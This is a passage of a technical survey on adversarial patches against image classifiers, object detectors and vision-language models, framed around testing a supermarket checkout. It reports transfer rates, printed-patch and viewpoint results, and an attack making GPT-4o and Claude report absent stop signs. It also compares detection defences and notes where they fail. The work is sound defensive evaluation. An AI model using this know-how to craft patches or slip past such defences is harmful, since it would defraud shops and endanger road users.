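Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, built a ready-made version of the digital test. They optimised ten patches, each for a different target label, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar". Each patch had to work on three classifiers at once: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. The patches measure 50 by 50 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. The researchers pasted each one into the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and random shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre, which made 50,000 test images. They then ran 127 classifiers on them. The results for the three surrogates and three ordinary models that played no part in the optimisation were:

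| Model | Used to make the patches | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |

MobileNet's accuracy fell by 19.6 points, although its figure in the last column makes it look nearly immune. If the supermarket ran MobileNet and its pictures behaved like ImageNet's, 10,000 attempts would produce about 170 instances of the patch's target label and roughly 1,960 extra errors of all kinds. Part of the accuracy loss comes from the patch covering some of the image. Pintor and colleagues tested random patches on all 127 models and found that clean accuracy predicted accuracy under random patches well. It predicted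 accuracy under optimised patches less well, so a defender can't choose a patch-resistant model by its clean accuracy alone.

A targeted patch causes errors more often than it produces its chosen label because the latter requires ranking that label above all the others. On an unfamiliar model, the patch may be strong enough to displace the right label but too weak to put the chosen one first. The top-five results support this explanation. The target label came first on 9.0% of GoogLeNet's images but was among the top five on 32.6%. For MobileNet, the figures are 1.7% and 8.3%.

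An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the model gives can drop the second requirement. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared cameras that only has to move the image away from its correct category. It attacks CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In the paper's examples, one CLIP model labels people "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" or "frisbee", with probabilities from 50% to 93%. These are selected infrared images, but a targeted score for any one of those labels would have missed most of the failures.

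Three of the classifiers that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail had been trained to resist faint changes spread over the whole image, which are a different threat from a patch. The patches made these classifiers choose the attacker's target class on at most 0.5% of images, but still lowered their accuracy by 13 to 15.5 percentage points. Training on much larger photograph collections gave mixed results. One such model lost 6.4 points, falling from 83.8% to 77.4%, while another lost 22.8, the same as GoogLeNet.

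### Why old patches may understate the risk

All three surrogate models used to make ImageNet-Patch were out by 2016. An attacker today would choose surrogates closer to the models now in use. *IAP* (2025), which tested hard-to-see patches on several older networks, found that transfer depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are in architecture and size. A new classifier that does well on ImageNet-Patch may be robust or may just be very unlike AlexNet, and the benchmark can't show which. Pintor and colleagues, who created the benchmark, call it a quick first check and say that attacking the target model directly gives a more accurate answer.

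The detector results from the cut-out project show the same dependence on similarity. A patch made on YOLOv2 lowered the score of the smallest YOLOv5 model to 33.9, compared with 91.9 for random pixels. On the largest YOLOv5 model, the patch lowered the score only to 77.8, compared with 88.4 for random pixels. The effect of the pattern shrank from 58 points to about 11 within one family of detectors.

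The method of attack matters as well as the surrogate. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, report a stop sign that wasn't there. They used 992 driving scenes, three CLIP models as surrogates, and patches that covered about 1% of the picture. Their method succeeded in 40.3% of scenes against GPT-4o, 37.2% against Llama 3.2 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier patch methods succeeded in 1.5% and 1.9% of scenes against GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged whether the attacks succeeded, and none of these three models is current. Still, a defender who had tested GPT-4o with only the earlier methods would have underestimated the new attack's success rate by a factor of about 20.

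Guo and colleagues computed a new patch for each scene, in about two and a half minutes, instead of one shared patch. Making a patch that works on one known picture is much easier than making one that works on every picture. But they allowed each pixel to change only slightly so that the patch would be hard to see, a limit that doesn't apply to a conspicuous sticker. The 40.3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a shared patch could do to the same model.

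Some results that look like transfer are white-box results. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into tiles and compares every tile with the others. They had trained all four to detect whether a picture contains a person. Attack success ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%, and the paper presents this as evidence that patches transfer from older convolutional networks to transformers. But its table lists a separate optimisation run for each target model, so mainly the technique carried over. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image, which can be enough to hide a person whatever the pattern, and the study had no random control to measure that effect. The results do show that transformers aren't immune to patches, but they don't give a success rate for a patch made on somebody else's model.

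At the other extreme, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a patch was practically useful only against the model it was made for. This was true between convolutional networks and transformers, and the paper reports the same limit for patches made on all the models together. The patches did carry over to new street scenes. Segmentation models label every pixel, so a patch has to cause errors far from itself to do much damage. A classifier may be easier to fool because it gives only one answer per image.

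Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, offer a way of thinking about when transfer should happen. Inside a network, an image becomes a list of numbers called features. Suppose a matrix A converts the surrogate's features into the target's, with an error that changes by at most ε when the patch appears. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by a distance d, it must move the target's by at least

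σ·d − ε,

where σ is the smallest singular value of A, meaning the least that A stretches any direction. For a pair of robot-control models, they found that a linear conversion explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. That is substantial for two separately trained models and makes transfer plausible. It doesn't guarantee transfer, because if A flattens even one direction, σ is zero and the bound is empty. Moving the features also isn't the same as changing the answer.

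The high and low figures conflict less than they seem to, because the high ones mostly come from patches made on the target model itself or for one particular picture. A fixed patch is usually much less effective on a model it wasn't made on, but its success rate varies so much with the pair of models that the supermarket can't rely on a published figure. If the chain knows which public model its supplier started from, patches made on that model are the most informative to test.

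### From screen to print

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) compared the same patches as digital files and as printed stickers. The paper tested them against two older detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence in the right object was 0.97. Digital patches lowered it to 0.66. The same patches, printed on a professional machine that costs about $35,000, lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop.

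Average confidence is hard to interpret because a system acts on whether confidence passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, and the printed patches in none. For the potted plant, both detectors were slightly more confident with the printed patch than with no patch.

Biton and colleagues blame the printer's colours and the camera's noise. On average, 99% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its photographed print, but 78% also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the size of the differences is more informative than the number of pixels that changed. The largest change at any pixel averaged 221 on a scale of 255 after printing, compared with 75 between the repeated photographs.

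These results don't show that printing makes patches harmless. The stickers were made with a software library's default settings, and the next experiment shows that a maker who prepares for printing can do better. Zhu and colleagues report consistently high success for their printed patches, but they give only example pictures and no rates. The cut-out project, which measured physical performance carefully, also tried its patches on detectors they were not made for. It showed the patches to a real camera on a screen rather than on paper, and the transfer was too poor to report. A defender should use the digital test to find the most dangerous patches without printing them all, then print those and some of the weaker ones, because their ranking may change on paper.

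### One printed patch from many viewpoints

A shopper can't choose exactly how a sticker will face the camera. Yuan and Zhang measured how much viewpoint matters. For each of seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, they made a targeted patch from a single view and stuck the printed patch on the object. They then photographed it from many positions, taking about 305 images per scene. The patches covered a fifth of the object by default. They tested the patches on the same vision transformer classifier they had used to make them, so the results are white-box evidence about viewpoint and don't show whether the patches transfer between models.

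For each photograph they also made two predictions. One came from the usual shortcut of warping the flat patch and pasting it over a clean picture. For the other, they built a three-dimensional computer reconstruction of the scene, attached the patch to the object's surface and rendered the view from the camera's position. This second method is AdvScene. The targeted success rates were:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted overlay | AdvScene |
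|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

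The pasted overlay differs from the true rate by only 6.5 points overall because its errors largely cancel in the average. Close up and at a steep angle, it predicts success in 60% of cases where the real sticker almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres, it underestimates how often the printed patch works. AdvScene's 99.3% agreement also depends on errors cancelling, since it overestimates the patch's success rate by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, so Yuan and Zhang rely on it only at shorter distances.

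In the row for 1 to 3 metres, the printed patch did best at the steepest angles, which looks odd. With only seven objects, one or two scenes may dominate this row, so it isn't enough to establish a general rule about angles.

The researchers then rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes with everyday objects, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. The patches succeeded most often near the view they were made for, and less often as the camera moved away from it. Larger patches had a higher peak success rate but failed at the same extremes of distance and angle. Expectation over Transformation, the averaging over random views introduced earlier, was the only technique for preparing a patch for the physical world that widened the range substantially. Without it, the patches had almost no success across viewpoints. Restricting the patch to printable colours made little difference.

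This helps explain why printed patches did so much better here than in the test by Biton and colleagues, although the two studies also differ in their models, objects and measures of success. The supermarket should therefore report the patch's success by position on the tray and by tilt, and weight each condition by how often it occurs. The till's fixed camera limits the range of views, and a shopper can learn where to put the sticker.

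### Commercial traffic-sign systems

The tests so far measure models, but a product also includes cameras, filters and rules. The clearest study of the difference comes from cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system under real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked how general such results are. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition: A Commercial Systems Perspective*, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

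They tested four recent car models from leading brands on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign. For each pair they tried three published methods of hiding a sign, including the one behind the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, with patches made on each of two surrogate detectors, for 30 combinations in total. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked that these worked on the surrogates, with success rates of 60.5% to 98.7%.

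All three runs failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. All three succeeded in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The method with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% never succeeded, while the one with 18.9% accounted for one of the two successful combinations.

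Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign when they reached its position. Because such a car remembers a sign after a single detection, a patch that hides a sign must work every time, while a patch that creates a false sign has to work only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a patch that hides it 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while one that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied measures of this kind to earlier hiding attacks, some with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even in white-box tests.

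Memory probably isn't the main reason for the 28 failures, though, because the only car without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the only car they fooled has it. Differences between the surrogates and the commercial models seem at least as likely a cause. These differences also reconcile the study with the 2019 report. Some patches fool some products completely and repeatably, but most patches fail on most products, so no car in the study had a success rate close to the 6.67% average.

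The systems in these cars detect signs, so their rates don't carry over to a classifier, but the lesson about counting does. A till may take several pictures and accept the first confident answer, or it may take a vote among the answers. The chain should therefore apply the till's actual rule and count each whole transaction as a success or failure.

### How many trials a low success rate needs

Wang and colleagues wrote that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for single combinations, because all three runs came out the same. An exact bound is still available, and it shows how little three runs can establish. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the upper 95% limit:

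p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3 this is 63%. A car that resisted an attack three times out of three might still fall for it more than half the time. For larger n the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The same formula gives the number of trials a defender needs, provided that none of them succeeds:

| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed with no success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
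| 5% | 59 |
| 1.7% | 175 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When some trials do succeed, the defender needs an interval. Suppose the supermarket photographs a printed sticker 300 times and the till charges for onions five times. The observed rate p̂ is 1.67%. The Wilson interval, which behaves well for rates near zero, is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here z²/2n is 0.0064, the term after the ± sign is 0.0158 and the divisor is 1.0128. The interval runs from 0.7% to 3.8%. For 10,000 users with one attempt each, that means anything from about 70 to about 380 expected successes. If the chain's decision would be the same at both ends, it can stop testing.

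The calculation assumes independent trials, but photographs of one sticker on one bag are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 photographs consist of ten arrangements with 30 pictures each, and outcomes within an arrangement have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as large, and the 300 pictures carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. With no successes, the upper limit would be about 3.8% instead of 1%. Thirty more pictures of the same arrangement add little information compared with pictures of a new bag, at a different till or at another time of day.

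The same problem affects the choice of patches. ImageNet-Patch contains 50,000 images but only ten different patches, so for predicting how an eleventh would do, the sample is closer to ten than to 50,000. The sampling error on MobileNet's 1.7%, about a tenth of a point when calculated from all 50,000 images, therefore understates the uncertainty about a new patch. A chain with a fixed budget learns more from testing many patches on a few hundred pictures each than from testing a few patches on its whole archive.

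The chain should also keep the original photographs of the printed patches. When the supplier delivers a new model, the chain can run the same photographs through it overnight, and needs to take new ones at the tray only if the camera or the lighting has changed.

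## Detecting and removing patches in incoming images

An adversarial patch has to appear in the image to work, so a deployed system can search each image for one before acting on the classifier's answer. In most defences of this kind, software scores every region of the image by how much it looks or behaves like a patch, then applies a threshold to the scores to produce a mask marking the suspected area. The system then rejects the image, covers the area or repaints it.

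These defences are empirical, meaning they rest on experiments rather than proofs. Most results below come from static attacks, in which the patch maker did not take the defence into account.

### Rejecting, masking or repainting

A system can reject an image once it detects a patch, without locating it. The till then shows no price and prompts the shopper to turn the bag over or wait for an assistant. The sticker gains its user nothing, but each false alarm delays an honest customer, and a prankster could stop the tills by leaving stickers on the trays. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) object in *DISPATCH* that an alert doesn't help the model find the right answer. This is a serious drawback for a car, which needs an answer within a fraction of a second, but it matters less in a shop with staff nearby.

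A masking defence covers the suspected area, usually with black, and the model classifies the rest of the image. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, point out that masking loses no information if the patch has already replaced everything beneath it, as a printed sticker does. However, the black shape can itself cause errors. Ma and colleagues found that the object detectors Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes reported an object where a defence had blacked out a patch. Liu and colleagues suggest training the model further on images with random black blocks.

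Repainting, also called inpainting, fills the area with content that fits its surroundings. Mistakenly repainting part of the background does little harm, but if the defense repaints part of the fruit, the classifier labels a partly invented picture, and neither the shopper nor the chain finds out.

*SpaNN* (2025) describes a simple way to use repainting to detect attacks. The system classifies both the original picture and the repainted one, and reports an attack only if the labels differ. If the software wrongly flags a leaflet beside the cherries as a patch, both labels are still "cherries", so the shopper gets no false alarm. But the system misses an attack when the repainting leaves enough of the sticker for the label to stay "onions".

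### Regions that control the answer

A shared patch has to change the label in scenes its maker has never seen. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used that property to catch it, in an early defence mainly for classifiers. SentiNet works in five steps:

1. Grad-CAM, a technique that traces a network's answer back through its last layers, produces a saliency map. The map shows how much each region contributed to the label, and SentiNet keeps the regions above 15% of its maximum.
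2. These regions may include part of the real object. SentiNet therefore classifies separate segments of the picture, takes the two most confident other labels, and makes extra masks that leave out the regions supporting them.
3. It pastes each suspect region into 100 clean images and counts how many receive the suspect label.
4. It fills the same region with random noise, pastes that into the images and records the classifier's average confidence.
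5. It flags the picture if the two results together fall outside the range that clean pictures produce.

The noise serves the same purpose as the random control pattern in the supermarket's own tests. An optimised sticker might make the classifier label 90 of the 100 images "onions", while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident. A harmless region usually changes few labels, or is so large that the noise lowers the classifier's confidence. A very distinctive harmless object can still cause a false alarm. For example, a photograph of onions on a paper bag might give the same results as a patch in both tests.

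Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on the classifier VGG-16 with Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of each ImageNet picture. The patch fooled VGG-16 on 338 of 400 pictures, and SentiNet flagged 333 of those. The team also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch next to it. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames with the patch, but also 9.8% of the 610 frames without it. A majority vote over ten frames removed both kinds of error, although the video test used only one object. The toaster patch also covered far more of each picture than the supermarket's 5 cm sticker, which covers less than 2%.

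SentiNet needs a set of clean images and access to the model's gradients, but no examples of patches. It is less suitable for detecting a patch made for one known image, because such a patch doesn't have to work on other images.

*Jujutsu* (2021) also starts from a saliency map. For patches covering 7% of the image, it reports detecting over 97% of attacks with a false positive rate, the share of clean images wrongly flagged, of 0.67%. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues later found in *Jedi* (2023) that Jujutsu located only about 11% of the patches in their ImageNet test. They counted a patch as located if the area it shared with the mask was more than half of their combined area. The two tests used different patches and measured different things. Jujutsu can correctly flag an attack even if its mask is in the wrong place, but it needs a correctly placed mask to repair the image.

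In *Concept-Based Masking*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) present a newer defence for classifiers that blurs the most influential parts of every image, without first deciding whether it contains a patch. They first collect reference images for each label and use a technique called CRAFT to break the network's internal activations into recurring patterns, or concepts. For cherries, these might correspond to stalks or shiny skin. They then rank the concepts by how much each affects the prediction. When a new image arrives, the software takes the two top-ranked concepts for the predicted label and, for each, blurs the 5% of pixels where it is most active.

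The reasoning is that a patch must activate an influential concept to change the label, so the blur should fall on the patch. On a clean picture, the blur falls on the evidence for the right answer instead. This defence therefore has no false alarms in the usual sense, but it puts every picture at some risk of misclassification.

The researchers tested it with a ResNet-50 classifier on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Among pictures that a patch had successfully attacked, the defence restored the right label in 94.4% of cases for patches covering 1% of the image, 96.0% for 2% and 95.9% for 3%. PatchCleanser, a masking defence that comes with proofs, restored 90.3% to 92.2% in the same test. The amount of blur matters a great deal:

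| Pixels blurred per concept | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on successfully attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 52.1–61.8% |
| 3% | 98.8% | 86.9–88.2% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 94.4–96.0% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 95.6–97.9% |

The undefended classifier scored 99.8% on clean images, so these ten classes are easy to tell apart. A till that has to distinguish several kinds of apple may lose more accuracy when the software blurs the fruit's most distinctive part. Mehrotra and colleagues also leave open how well the defence would work against a patch designed to manipulate the concepts.

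### Regions with unusual texture

Jedi works on both classifiers and object detectors, and relies on how varied the pixels in a patch are. It measures this with Shannon entropy. If pₖ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

A window of a single colour has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the pixels spread more evenly over many values. Tarchoun and colleagues tracked the entropy of a patch during optimisation. The patch started as a uniform square, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and ended up close to that of random noise. They think this happens because a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area. The patches they collected had a mean entropy about 30% higher than that of natural images, but the two distributions overlapped slightly.

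Jedi computes the entropy of every window and keeps those above

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in known clean images. The operator sets w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current picture. The software then discards small scattered regions, which usually come from the edges of ordinary objects. An autoencoder, here a small network trained on likely patch shapes and positions, completes the outline of what remains. Finally, Jedi repaints the area from its border inwards, using weighted averages of nearby pixels.

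A small example shows how a harmless object can cause a false alarm. Each window here has only 16 pixels, and the numbers are invented:

| Window | Number of pixels with each brightness | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty tray | 12, 4 | 0.81 |
| Cherries | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 1.75 |
| Colourful recipe leaflet | 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.50 |
| Adversarial sticker | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.00 |

Suppose clean windows have a mean entropy of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two weights add up to 2. The threshold is then 1.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.3, so Jedi marks both the sticker and the leaflet. If the operator raises the sum of the weights to 3, the threshold becomes 2.7, and Jedi no longer marks the leaflet but also misses any patch with an entropy of 2.5.

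The formula counts pixel values and ignores their arrangement, so shuffling the leaflet's pixels into unreadable noise would leave its entropy at 2.50. Discarding scattered regions doesn't help, because the leaflet is a compact rectangle like a sticker. A poster behind the till or a shopper's patterned shirt can cause the same error.

If the leaflet lies next to the cherries, repainting it probably does no harm. Repainting a printed net around a bag of oranges is a bigger problem, since it may also remove the peel from the image. The chain can reduce such errors by computing μ and σ from its own pictures, including ones of seasonal packaging, rather than from general photographs.

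Tarchoun and colleagues report these results for patches made with the method of Brown and colleagues, on a ResNet-50 classifier:

| Photographs | Accuracy without a patch | With a patch | With a patch and Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.1% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 72.2% | 26.9% | 66.4% |

Results on object detectors suggest that Jedi's effectiveness depends on the surroundings. In a controlled indoor setting, Jedi raised a detector's average precision under attack from 39.6 to 88.2, close to the 91.5 it scored without a patch. On outdoor pictures of pedestrians, Jedi raised the score only from 12.2 to 28.0, compared with 53.2 without a patch. Streets and trees contain many high-entropy textures, which may explain part of the difference.

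Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) look for edges instead, because patches contain many edges and fine details. On a subset of two collections, one of them photographs of printed patches, the area shared by their masks and the patches was over 88% of the combined area. A leaflet full of small print also has many edges, so this method probably produces similar false alarms.

Entropy doesn't distinguish fine speckles from large blotches. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, measure contrast separately at several scales, using a wavelet transform. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), converts the picture to shades of grey from 0 to 1 and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If a block has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, the transform computes

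(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2,

which capture the contrast between columns, rows and diagonals. The block's score is the square root of the sum of their squares. To find coarser patterns, ASD repeats the calculation on a half-size version of the picture, and then once more. It smooths the scores, marks those above a threshold of 0.17 at the finest scale, 0.34 at the next and 0.68 at the coarsest, and blurs everything it has marked.

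A shirt with stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 0.8 and 0.4, scores 0.4 at the finest scale, more than twice the threshold, so ASD blurs the shirt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that conspicuous T-shirts cause false alarms, but argue that these rarely matter because an object detector can find the person without the pattern. This argument is reasonable for people but much weaker for fruit, because a produce classifier may need this kind of fine texture to tell a netted melon from a smooth one.

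The method needs no example patches, but a low-contrast pattern can stay below the threshold. The researchers therefore combine ASD with a model trained to resist faint changes. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet values at scale i change by at most 2ⁱε. From this they conclude that any pattern ASD misses must be faint enough for the trained model to handle. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show that small changes in wavelet values imply small changes in pixels. A large area of flat colour can differ greatly from what it covers and still have almost no contrast within it.

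Their tests with real clothing fit this objection. On videos of people wearing a high-contrast adversarial pattern, ASD raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 0.2 to 85.9. On adversarial camouflage with large patches of four colours, it raised the score only from 5.9 to 19.0. Without ASD, the specially trained detector scored 99.0 on the first pattern and 100 on the second.

Zhang and colleagues included one test on a classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist faint changes. They used patches that covered 10% of each ImageNet picture, with five target labels. The attack failed on 16% to 76% of pictures without ASD, depending on the label, and on 79% to almost 100% with it. Zhang and colleagues call these figures accuracies, but the figures count every picture not given the target label, even if the classifier gave it another wrong one.

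### Regions that resemble earlier patches

In these methods, people set the threshold based on their assumptions about what distinguishes a patch. Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence for object detectors, learns this distinction from examples. Liu and colleagues generated 55,000 patched images for each of two photograph collections and trained a segmentation network to mark the patches. They then trained the network further on patches optimised to evade it.

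SAC also fills gaps in the network's mask by assuming that the patch is a square of one of several known sizes. It compares the mask with every possible square of those sizes and covers any square that disagrees with the mask on no more than a chosen share γ of the square's area. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a γ of 0.2, the network can get up to 2,000 pixels wrong and SAC will still cover the entire patch. This guarantee holds only if the network's errors stay within the limit, which nothing ensures. To handle patches of other shapes, SAC also covers the network's original mask.

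SAC's main test used Faster R-CNN and patches computed separately for each picture, a stronger attack than one shared patch. On COCO photographs, patches of 100 by 100 pixels lowered mean average precision from 49.0 to 14.4, and SAC raised it back to 45.0. On overhead images from xView, patches of 75 by 75 pixels lowered it from 27.2 to 7.1, and SAC raised it back to 23.6.

Liu and colleagues also used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of 60 printed patches. They trained on 54 of the patches and tested on the other six. The number of test photographs in which the detector reported the attacker's chosen object fell from 11 of 138 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). With counts this small, the percentages are less precise than they look.

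A learned defence may fail on patches that differ from its training examples. Ma and colleagues found that SAC helped against an ordinary printed-style patch but hardly at all against natural-looking patches or adversarial clothing. *The Unseen Adversaries* tested for the same problem using the ten patches from ImageNet-Patch. Each image was passed through an existing network, and a simple classifier was trained on the resulting features to tell clean images from patched ones. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, AdaBoost with VGG16 features was at least 99% accurate on COCO images for all ten patches. On patches missing from the training set, features from a vision transformer generalised better than those from VGG16. A defender who compared the two networks only on known patches could therefore choose the one that does worse on new patches.

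### Regions that don't fit the rest of the picture

A sticker usually has little to do with the scene around it. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use this to find patches for object detectors without any example patches or training. PAD, short for patch-agnostic defence, combines two clues. One is mutual information,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

which measures how much knowing region B reduces the uncertainty about region A. Neighbouring pieces of a brick wall tell a lot about each other, while a patch should tell little about the wall. PAD computes this measure between each window and its four neighbours.

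The other clue PAD uses is image quality. It resaves the picture as a JPEG at several quality levels and measures how much each region changes. A region from another source with a different compression history should change by a different amount from its surroundings.

PAD adds the two maps and keeps the highest-scoring pixels. It removes specks and fills small gaps, then compares the result with outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a general tool that divides a picture into its visible parts. It blacks out every part that overlaps enough with the suspected area. The threshold for keeping a pixel is a fixed percentile of each picture's scores, so some pixels exceed it even in a clean picture. PAD relies on the later steps to remove these pixels, but a compact poster with a clear outline could well remain flagged and be blacked out.

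The compression clue should be strongest when somebody has pasted the patch in digitally, because a camera compresses a printed sticker and the fruit together in the same way. PAD still has some effect on printed patches. When Ma and colleagues filmed a person indoors with a printed patch attached, the patch hid the person from the detector YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defence and in 39% with PAD.

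Their own method, DisPatch, uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures like those in its training data. *The Unseen Adversaries* lists an earlier defence by Kang and colleagues from 2023, known as DIFFender, which also uses diffusion to locate the patch. DisPatch works as follows:

1. It lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares over the picture. The diffusion model repaints the white squares using the black ones as context, and then the black squares using the white ones.
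2. It combines the results into a fully repainted picture and measures how much each pixel differs from the original.
3. It sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little. It replaces the first group with the repainted version and keeps the original pixels in the second.

The method relies on patches looking unlike the diffusion model's training data, so that they change more than ordinary objects do when repainted. It needs no patch examples, but the diffusion model must be trained on the kind of scene it repaints. In the experiments, both this model and the object detectors were trained on COCO. A supermarket would need a model trained on images of its produce, or the model might repaint an unfamiliar fruit as a common one.

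Sorting the pixels always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces part of every picture, even clean ones. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the replacement resembles the original. However, the harm depends on the size of the squares. With a grid of 16 by 16, small objects sometimes disappeared, and with 64 by 64, the model had too little context and left a visible checkerboard.

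DisPatch was tested on pictures of pedestrians with three object detectors and three kinds of attack. The height of each patch was 20% to 25% of the diagonal of the box around the person. The attacks lowered average precision from 93.9 to 68.6. DisPatch raised it to 89.3, and PAD raised it to 87.2. In the indoor test with a printed patch, DisPatch reduced the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the person from 99% to 20%. A person counted as missed whenever the detector's confidence was below 90%, which is a strict standard.

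DisPatch was less effective on the APRICOT photographs, whose patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. The share of photographs in which the detector reported any false object at the patch fell from 42.4% to 24.8%. The share in which it reported the attacker's chosen object fell from 8.2% to 1.3%, but that figure leaves out most of the remaining false objects.

### What the defences cost in time and clean accuracy

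The measurements below come from different models, pictures and computers, so only large differences in time mean much. Average precision is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Measured by | Type of model | Added time per image | Effect without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Chou and colleagues | Classifier | About 2.5 s | Wrongly flags 4.8% of images |
| Jedi | Tarchoun and colleagues | Classifier | About a tenth of PatchCleanser's | Spoils 2.8% of images on which the patch had failed |
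| Concept-based masking | Mehrotra and colleagues | Classifier | Not reported | Accuracy falls from 99.8% to 97.9% |
| SAC | Liu and colleagues | Object detector | One pass of a small network, plus mask completion | Average precision stays at 49.0 |
| PAD | Ma and colleagues | Object detectors | Over a minute | Average precision stays at 93.9 |
| DisPatch | Ma and colleagues | Object detectors | 0.32 s | Average precision rises from 93.9 to 95.1 |
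| ASD | Zhang and colleagues | Object detector | 0.034 s | Average precision rises from 96.0 to 96.1 |

SentiNet's 2.5 seconds is partly an estimate. Segmenting the image took 2 seconds and computing the saliency map took 0.4. Classifying the pasted images took another 2.5 seconds in the test, but Chou and colleagues expected better software to reduce that to 0.1, and the total counts only the 0.1. The figure for Jedi is a comparison with PatchCleanser using a grid of 6 by 6 masks; with a 2 by 2 grid, PatchCleanser took about as long as Jedi. PAD is clearly too slow for a till, while a shopper would hardly notice the delay from DisPatch or ASD.

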